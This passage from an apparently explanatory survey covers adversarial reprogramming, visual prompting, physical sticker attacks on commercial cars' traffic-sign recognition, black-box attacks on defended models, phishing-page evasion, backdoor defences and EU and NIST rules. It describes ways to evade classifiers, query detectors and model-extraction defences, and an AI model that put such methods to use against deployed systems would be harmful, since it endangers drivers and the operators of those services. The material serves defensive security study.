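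These rates may not hold in practice. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it, and they assumed unlimited memory for old queries. They also measured false alarms on varied photographs. A hospital that submits only skin images might look much like an attacker, and the experiments included no such user. The query totals are also surprisingly low. They equal the number of test images times q + 1, but the attacker is supposed to make ten passes over a larger training set, so a complete attack would presumably need many more queries and accounts.

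### From attack to adaptation

Tsai and Chen also worked with Chao-Han Huck Yang on Voice2Series (2021), the source of the error bound based on the distance between two sets of data. They reprogrammed acoustic models, which process recorded speech, to classify other measurements taken over time. *Efficient Black-Box Speaker Verification Model Adaptation with Reprogramming and Backend Learning* (2023) cites later uses for music genres, spoken commands and speech recognition in additional languages.

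Once accuracy on the new task became the goal, researchers paid more attention to the label mapping. The frequency method counts how often the network gives each of its labels to the images of each new class. It pairs the class and label with the highest count, crosses both out, and repeats. Suppose the counts are:

| New class | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 0 |
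| B | 45 | 5 | 30 |

The method pairs A with label 1 and then B with label 3, which fits 80 images. Pairing A with label 2 and B with label 1 would fit 85, so the method doesn't always find the best mapping.

The counts also change as the program changes. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (2022) found that labels chosen before training often no longer fit afterwards, so it recalculated the mapping throughout training. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (2024) describes this iterative method as updating the mapping once per pass through the data. *AutoVP* (2023) includes an option that, instead of using the counts, pairs classes whose names have similar meanings, as measured by CLIP's text encoder.

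Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, call the program a visual prompt, by analogy with the text prompts given to language models. Theirs is a frame 30 pixels wide, added over the edges of a full-size image. On CLIP, whose labels are text, it needs no arbitrary label mapping. They compared it with two standard ways of adapting a network. A linear probe leaves the network unchanged and trains a new final layer on its outputs, and full fine-tuning trains all the weights. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on six of their 12 datasets:

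| New task | Text labels only | Text labels and visual prompt | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 40.0% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 97.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5.1% | 88.4% | 65.4% | 95.7% |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 20.2% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| Flowers | 61.9% | 70.3% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Food | 79.8% | 78.9% | 84.6% | 80.5% |
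| Average of all 12 | 54.2% | 78.2% | 83.1% | 86.9% |

The visual prompt beat the linear probe on the first three tasks and lost on the other nine. It helped most where CLIP did badly without it, and slightly lowered accuracy on food. Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?*, also found that visual prompts can help considerably on tasks unlike the training data. Their score predicts which of the two methods will do better with up to 91% accuracy, in as little as a hundredth of the time full training takes.

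Ordinary image classifiers gain much less from a visual prompt than CLIP does. In tests by Bahng and colleagues, a linear probe beat visual prompting on these classifiers by about 40 percentage points on average. Their arbitrary fixed label mapping accounts for some of the gap, but better mappings don't close it on every task. In later white-box tests of an ImageNet transformer with a learned mapping, reprogramming reached 96.7% accuracy on satellite images but only 6.2% on car models.

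Reprogramming trains far fewer values than full fine-tuning, an advantage its supporters often cite, but a linear probe can need even fewer. The frame has 69,840 values, while ViT-B/32, a common vision transformer, has about 88 million weights. This transformer produces 768 outputs per image, so a linear probe for ten classes needs only 7,690 values. The probe has more values than the frame only when there are at least 91 classes.

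The number of trained values is also a poor guide to the computation required. To train a linear probe, one can run each image through the network once, store the outputs and train on those. Training a visual prompt means running each image forwards and backwards through the whole network on every pass through the data, and Bahng and colleagues made 1,000 passes. The advantage of a prompt is that someone who can't change the model can still use one. Bahng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who wears a pattern that makes cars' vision systems more likely to detect them.

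Security researchers have found other uses for reprogramming. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) defends against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. It transforms every input and rearranges the labels so that the trigger no longer works but ordinary images still get the right answer. *Repromia* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2026) trains a pattern that increases the difference between a model's responses to its training data and its responses to new data, which helps an attacker work out whether a particular record was in the training set.

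### Reprogramming a local model instead

Black-box reprogramming of a commercial service requires payment for every query, both while making the program and each time someone uses it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, move nearly all the work to a model on the user's own computer:

1. Send each training image to the service once, without a program, and record the probabilities it returns.
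2. Take a public image model, keep its weights fixed, and train a new final layer to reproduce those probabilities.
3. Compute a program for this local model, using exact gradients and the correct labels of the new task.
4. Use only the local model from then on.

They tested this on satellite images with ten classes and 16 training images per class. The services were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that takes images and text, and Clarifai. For comparison, they used Tsai and colleagues' method and BlackVIP, a later black-box method that generates a different pattern for each image. Costs cover both training and classifying the 8,100 test images:

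| Method | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o cost | Clarifai accuracy | Clarifai cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the service directly | 59.4% | $14.60 | – | – |
| Tsai and colleagues' method | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| Local model | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

The local method is clearly better here, but most of its accuracy doesn't come from the service. On the same images, a local model with a program and a linear probe reached 80.1% without any queries. With CLIP as the black-box service, first training the local model to copy CLIP's answers raised this to 85.7%. The result is a local model that has learned a little from GPT-4o, so calling it an adapted GPT-4o is misleading.

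The method can also greatly reduce accuracy on tasks the service does well. With CLIP as the service, average accuracy over ten datasets rose from 57.2% to 65.4%, but accuracy fell from 85.9% to 68.8% on food and from 65.2% to 43.2% on car models. Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to pay for the service for such tasks.

The first two steps resemble the training of a substitute in a black-box attack. An attacker who used them would send each image only once, so a detector of near-identical queries would find little. The service's owner would then have to guard against copying rather than reprogramming. Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, use learned patterns inside graph neural networks to spoil such copies.

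### Is a prompt a program?

Ye and colleagues argue that model reprogramming, prompt tuning and in-context instruction are forms of one phenomenon, which they call reprogrammability. Prompt tuning trains a few vectors and inserts them among those a model computes from its input. In-context instruction gives the model a description of the task or some worked examples. In all three, the weights stay fixed and the user changes what goes into the model or how its output is interpreted. Ye and colleagues classify the methods by whether the added material is fixed or learned, where it enters the model, how it combines with the input, and whether the output needs translating.

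Using the term "reprogramming" broadly makes it easier to compare methods that different research groups have given conflicting names. Prompt tuning is close to reprogramming, since both use gradient steps to produce an input that may mean nothing to a person. But Ye and colleagues define reprogrammability as the capacity of a fixed network to perform tasks outside its original training. An ImageNet classifier that counts squares fits that definition, while a model trained to follow instructions does not when it translates a sentence on request. Calling both "reprogrammed" obscures the surprising 2018 result that a network could do work nobody had designed it for.

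Ye and colleagues also say that all three methods exploit a network's sensitivity to its input, but instructions and learned patterns may rely on different kinds of sensitivity. GPT-4o classified 59.4% of the satellite images correctly from instructions alone, and adding learned patterns raised this by at most 0.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to ignore such patterns. If so, a model can be good at following instructions and still be hard to reprogram with learned patterns.

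Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the search for patterns may have failed. The prices they report imply that Tsai and colleagues' method made only about 32,000 training queries to GPT-4o. On LLaVA, an open model that also follows instructions, the method made about a million queries and still lowered accuracy from 40.1% to 34.1%. A program made with LLaVA's gradients reached 91.3%, so someone who has LLaVA's weights can reprogram it, and the same may be true of GPT-4o.

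## What the findings mean for classifiers in use

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker had the network's weights, or could at least query it freely, and submitted images as exact pixel values. Someone attacking a working system usually has less access to the classifier and less control over its input. The system may return only a label or an action, block accounts that submit too many images, and resize or compress each upload before classifying it. If the system uses a camera, the attacker controls only what is in front of the lens.

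But an attacker in the real world often has more freedom to change the input. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product whose attackers would need changes that nobody could notice, and in 2018 they found no convincing case. They describe several in which the attacker only has to meet a much looser condition:

| System | What the attacker can do | What the attacker has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
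| Filter for pirated sports broadcasts | Crop the picture, add a border, film a screen | Viewers can still follow the match |
| Face recognition that looks for banned visitors at a guarded entrance | Wear a disguise | The guards see an ordinary, uncovered face |
| Malware detector | Rewrite the code in any way | The program still does its harm |
| Phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner | Show the camera anything | Nothing |

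White-box access is sometimes realistic. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite a study in which 41% of phone apps that used machine learning had no protection for their models. But a network intrusion detector, which monitors traffic for break-ins, may give an attacker no output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) therefore considers gradient attacks impractical there and expects attackers to make simple changes without feedback.

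### From image files to printed objects

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work when printed and photographed. They printed original and altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception V3. Many of the altered pictures still fooled it. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the printouts also fooled an image-recognition app for phones.

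Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working after they are printed and photographed. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs correctly, but altered digital copies of 80 of them fool it. If it labels 20 of those 80 copies correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 25%.

The phone pointed almost straight at the page, but a car's camera rarely views a road sign from straight ahead. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) found that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks.

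*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) answered this objection by including the changes of view in the optimisation. If T is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a new distance or different lighting, and t is the target label, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\log P\big(t \mid T(x')\big)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[d\big(T(x'),T(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

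where d measures how different the altered object looks from the original. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 at one distance and 0.01 at two others, while a second pattern gives it 0.6 at all three. The average logarithm is −3.07 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so the attacker chooses the second. For solid objects, the transformation includes a simulation of how the object looks from each side. The researchers made such objects, the first of their kind, including a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles. The adversarial patch relies on the same averaging.

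In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make a classifier misread a real stop sign. The stickers were easy to see, but a passer-by might take them for graffiti.

### Tests on commercial cars

All these physical attacks targeted research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, in which printed signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition on the road.

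Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector (a model that locates objects in a picture as well as labelling them). One was a version of the sticker method by Eykholt and colleagues. Since the cars' software is secret, the researchers made the stickers on two public models and relied on transfer. Some of the cars recognised only stop signs or only speed limits, which left five pairs of car and sign, and so ten set-ups for each attack:

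| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Set-ups that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (the sticker method) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Each of the 30 set-ups had three runs. In two set-ups the car missed the stop sign every time, and in the other 28 the attack never succeeded. The success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE did worst in these tests, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car.

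Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with an independent probability p, then

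$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p^n,\qquad P(\text{fake sign registers}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack has a 90% chance of fooling the car at each of ten independent moments, it hides a real sign at all ten 35% of the time. If the chance is 50%, hiding succeeds 0.1% of the time, while a fake sign registers at least once 99.9% of the time. Real moments aren't independent, because a sticker that works in one video frame probably works in the next, so the true gap between hiding a sign and faking one is smaller. But when Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published attacks to account for memory, some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

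Memory doesn't explain the results on the cars themselves very well. All six set-ups failed on the one car without it, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. A simpler explanation is that stickers designed to fool public models often don't fool a manufacturer's private one.

The tests were also narrow. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park, which gave each car plenty of time to detect the sign. They did not test fake signs, which should be easier to pass off on a car that remembers the signs it detects. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. The two successes are still a concern, because the stickers hid a stop sign from a production car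 every time and the attackers had never seen its software.

### Black-box attacks on defended models

Most black-box attacks earned their reputation on undefended networks. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested them against ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, at a budget of 4/255. On an ordinary ResNet-50, three of the newest attacks changed between 81% and 90% of the labels. The same attacks nearly always failed against adversarially trained networks:

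| Attack | What the attacker uses | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L, a leading robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The model's weights | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square | Many queries | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| TREMBA | Substitutes and queries | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Substitutes and queries | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| LGV | One substitute | 2.9% | 1.0% |

These substitutes were ordinary networks. When the attacker used robust ones instead, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L but fell from 81% to 18% on the undefended ResNet-50. The attack therefore works best when the attacker correctly guesses whether the target is defended, and any published robust model could serve as a substitute for attacking other robust models.

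A defence can also look better in white-box tests than it is in use. One model on the leaderboard, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, resisted AutoAttack better than any other model tested. Yet several black-box attacks worked better against it than against models with much lower AutoAttack scores. Djilani and colleagues suspect this happened because the substitute models resembled its ordinary network.

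Earlier results were much less favourable to defenders. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences on each of two datasets against black-box attacks that adapted to the target, and seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25%. Most defences published at that time had not been tested against AutoAttack, whereas those in *RobustBlack* had all withstood it to some degree. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports that some attacks succeed notably more often when the attacker has more time to compute on their own machine, so an operator who tests with short runs may underestimate them.

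All these figures are for small changes to an image file, so an operator can't tell from them how a defended model would handle a sticker or a cropped picture. Models that give text answers about images also remain vulnerable. In 2025, Huang and colleagues lowered the scores of four such models with a single perturbation.

### Recorded attacks

Published lists of "real-world" attacks on machine learning mix crimes with experiments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. In some, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real criminal wants. In others, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. The attacks on face-recognition phones that Gilmer and colleagues cite belong to this second group, as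 do the sticker tests on cars. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) states that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced adversarial attacks on their products within three years, but it doesn't separate crimes from experiments either.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides from 2023, they say they found no evidence that any real incident was caused by adversarial examples. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a company may not notice a successful attack or may keep quiet about it.

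They also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector compares screenshots with known logos and login forms. In July 2022 it analysed several hundred thousand inputs and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest of those they looked at were merely unlike anything in the training data. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) overstates the result by describing all 9,174 as phishing sites that evaded the detector.

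The 100 pages used old and simple tricks:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Some of these tricks stop software from reading the text in a logo, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably did not use gradient calculations to make the pages, but admit that only the attackers could confirm this.

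The study's conclusion is limited by its sample, because analysts receive a page for review only if the detector is uncertain about it. An attacker with a good gradient method would try to make the detector confidently classify a page as harmless, and such a page would never have reached the sample. The study shows that crude methods are common and often work, but it can't show that sophisticated ones are rare.

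Their account of content moderation at Facebook explains why a crude attacker may have the advantage. An image classifier is the last of four layers against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. An attack that needs thousands of similar queries is likely to fail at the first layer. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and Facebook may respond to the same post in different ways. This description comes partly from an employee of Facebook's parent company and includes no detection rates, so it doesn't show how well the system works.

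There is solid evidence that people evade classifiers for gain. Spammers draw images that filters can't read, and pirates crop films or record them from a screen. There is no evidence that criminals use the gradient methods from the research literature. The slides end with the question "Do real attackers compute gradients?" and the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Do small perturbations matter for security?

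Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on defences against small perturbations has mostly studied attacks that no one carries out. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. For a driver who wants to avoid speeding fines, a spray that ruins every photograph of the number plate is better than a plate that the software misreads, because a person may check the picture. Cheque forgery does not need adversarial examples either, since people forged cheques long before software read them.

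They add that making a network robust can help some attackers, because robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. An attacker who is free to choose the image can submit ordinary photographs until the network mislabels one. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench mislabels about 21% of them, so this takes five attempts on average, compared with eleven for the best ordinary classifier.

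Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with part of this in a separate passage. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them, and reuse them on other models. Gradient-sign steps produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet one such step fools most undefended networks at the first attempt. A test on randomly chosen images would not reveal this. He also defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may later help security.

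The network that separated two spheres perfectly in random tests still failed under a gradient search, which shows that ordinary tests can miss errors. A real attacker could find such errors without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best one and repeats. This is the same search as a gradient attack, with guesses in place of the gradient.

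But success on the standard test doesn't carry over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ budget, and changed only the background around each digit. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. When they instead drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the network's weights, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

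If a classifier's robust accuracy is low, a determined attacker will therefore probably succeed, but high robust accuracy doesn't mean that the system is safe. The critics are right that these tests are of little use for predicting how often attacks will happen or what they will cost. To estimate that, an operator has to study the attackers, and the research is less helpful there. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only three papers gave a cost in money.

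Most papers count queries instead, which can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams evaded every detector with every page. The winners used only 320 queries, but their two experts took 42 days, including time spent watching their rivals. One person working alone finished within 12 days with 608 queries. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, but probably sent them with a script and did little work. For a criminal with no limit on queries, the fourth team's method may well have been the easiest.

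### Would anyone hijack a classifier to save money?

Adversarial reprogramming has no known criminal use. The incident searches found none, and the reprogramming studies since 2018 don't describe any. But the searches used the keyword "evasion", so they could easily have missed a case of stolen computation.

The costs make such cases unlikely. Zhang and colleagues paid about 0.18 cents per image to have GPT-4o classify satellite images, and at that price a million images would cost about $1,800. A program doesn't reduce this cost, because every image still requires a query. Making the program cost them about $58 more and didn't improve accuracy. Their local model was far cheaper and more accurate.

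An attacker who uses stolen or free accounts avoids the bill, but then faces rate limits and detectors of similar queries. The attacker also needs labelled examples of the new task to make the adversarial program. With those examples, they could instead train their own small classifier, which for simple tasks runs on an ordinary computer and is usually more accurate than the reprogrammed one. They would then have no need to evade a provider's rules about forbidden uses, which was the other proposed motive for reprogramming.

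Reprogramming might still make sense if a service could do something that no freely available model can. But a service that follows written instructions will often do the task on request, and if it refuses, the attacker is more likely to try other wording than to search for a pattern of pixels. For most operators, a more realistic danger is that someone will steal the model by training a copy on its answers, because the thief pays for each training image only once and then has the copy.

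### What NIST and the EU ask for

In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce the harm. It covers evasion, which includes adversarial examples, along with poisoned training data and attacks on privacy. Developers can use it to identify which attacks apply to their systems and to describe them in standard terms. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary, and it doesn't require developers to pass a test.

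Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. Developers must make them resilient to outsiders who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples). The article doesn't specify a norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a result such as 62% robust accuracy at 4/255 is relevant but doesn't show that a system complies.

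These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

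### Choosing a threat model

An operator can start by working out what a particular attacker gains from a particular wrong answer. Someone trying to get a pirated broadcast past a filter wants any label except "match found", can change the picture visibly, and can try again with a new account. The natural first test is to crop, reframe and re-film real broadcasts and send them through the whole system, including the step that resizes the video. Tests with small perturbations can come later, because a filter that fails when someone adds a border has a simpler weakness to repair first.

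The next step is to run black-box attacks with as many queries as the real system would allow, using both ordinary and robust substitute models. A white-box test is useful even if the weights are secret, because it estimates what would happen after a leak. It is essential if the operator uses a public model or ships the model inside an app. Defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge can also be worth having because, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, such attackers are more common.

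Whether to use an adversarially trained model depends on how often attacks occur. Let a be a model's accuracy on unaltered images and r its accuracy under attack. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall if the share of attacked images is above

$$\frac{a_{\text{ordinary}}-a_{\text{robust}}}{(a_{\text{ordinary}}-a_{\text{robust}})+(r_{\text{robust}}-r_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

The best ordinary ImageNet model classifies 91.0% of unaltered images correctly, but about 0% of attacked ones. The best robust model classifies 78.8% and 62.1% correctly. The robust model therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 16% of images (12.2/74.3) are attacked, and few systems face attacks that often. But if a mistake under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one image in 500. The calculation assumes that attackers keep their changes within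 4/255, so it favours the robust model where attackers can use cruder methods.

No available model removes the risk, so the operator also has to limit what one wrong label can do. A self-driving car already needs a safe response to a missing stop sign, because signs fall over and people steal them. If the car also checks a map and watches for crossing traffic, an attack on the sign causes much less harm. A phishing detector can send uncertain pages to an analyst, but it can also be wrong with high confidence, so the operator should review a random sample of the pages it accepts too. A face-recognition gate can require a badge as well as a face. Actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and account closures, can wait for a second check that doesn't use the same image or the same model.
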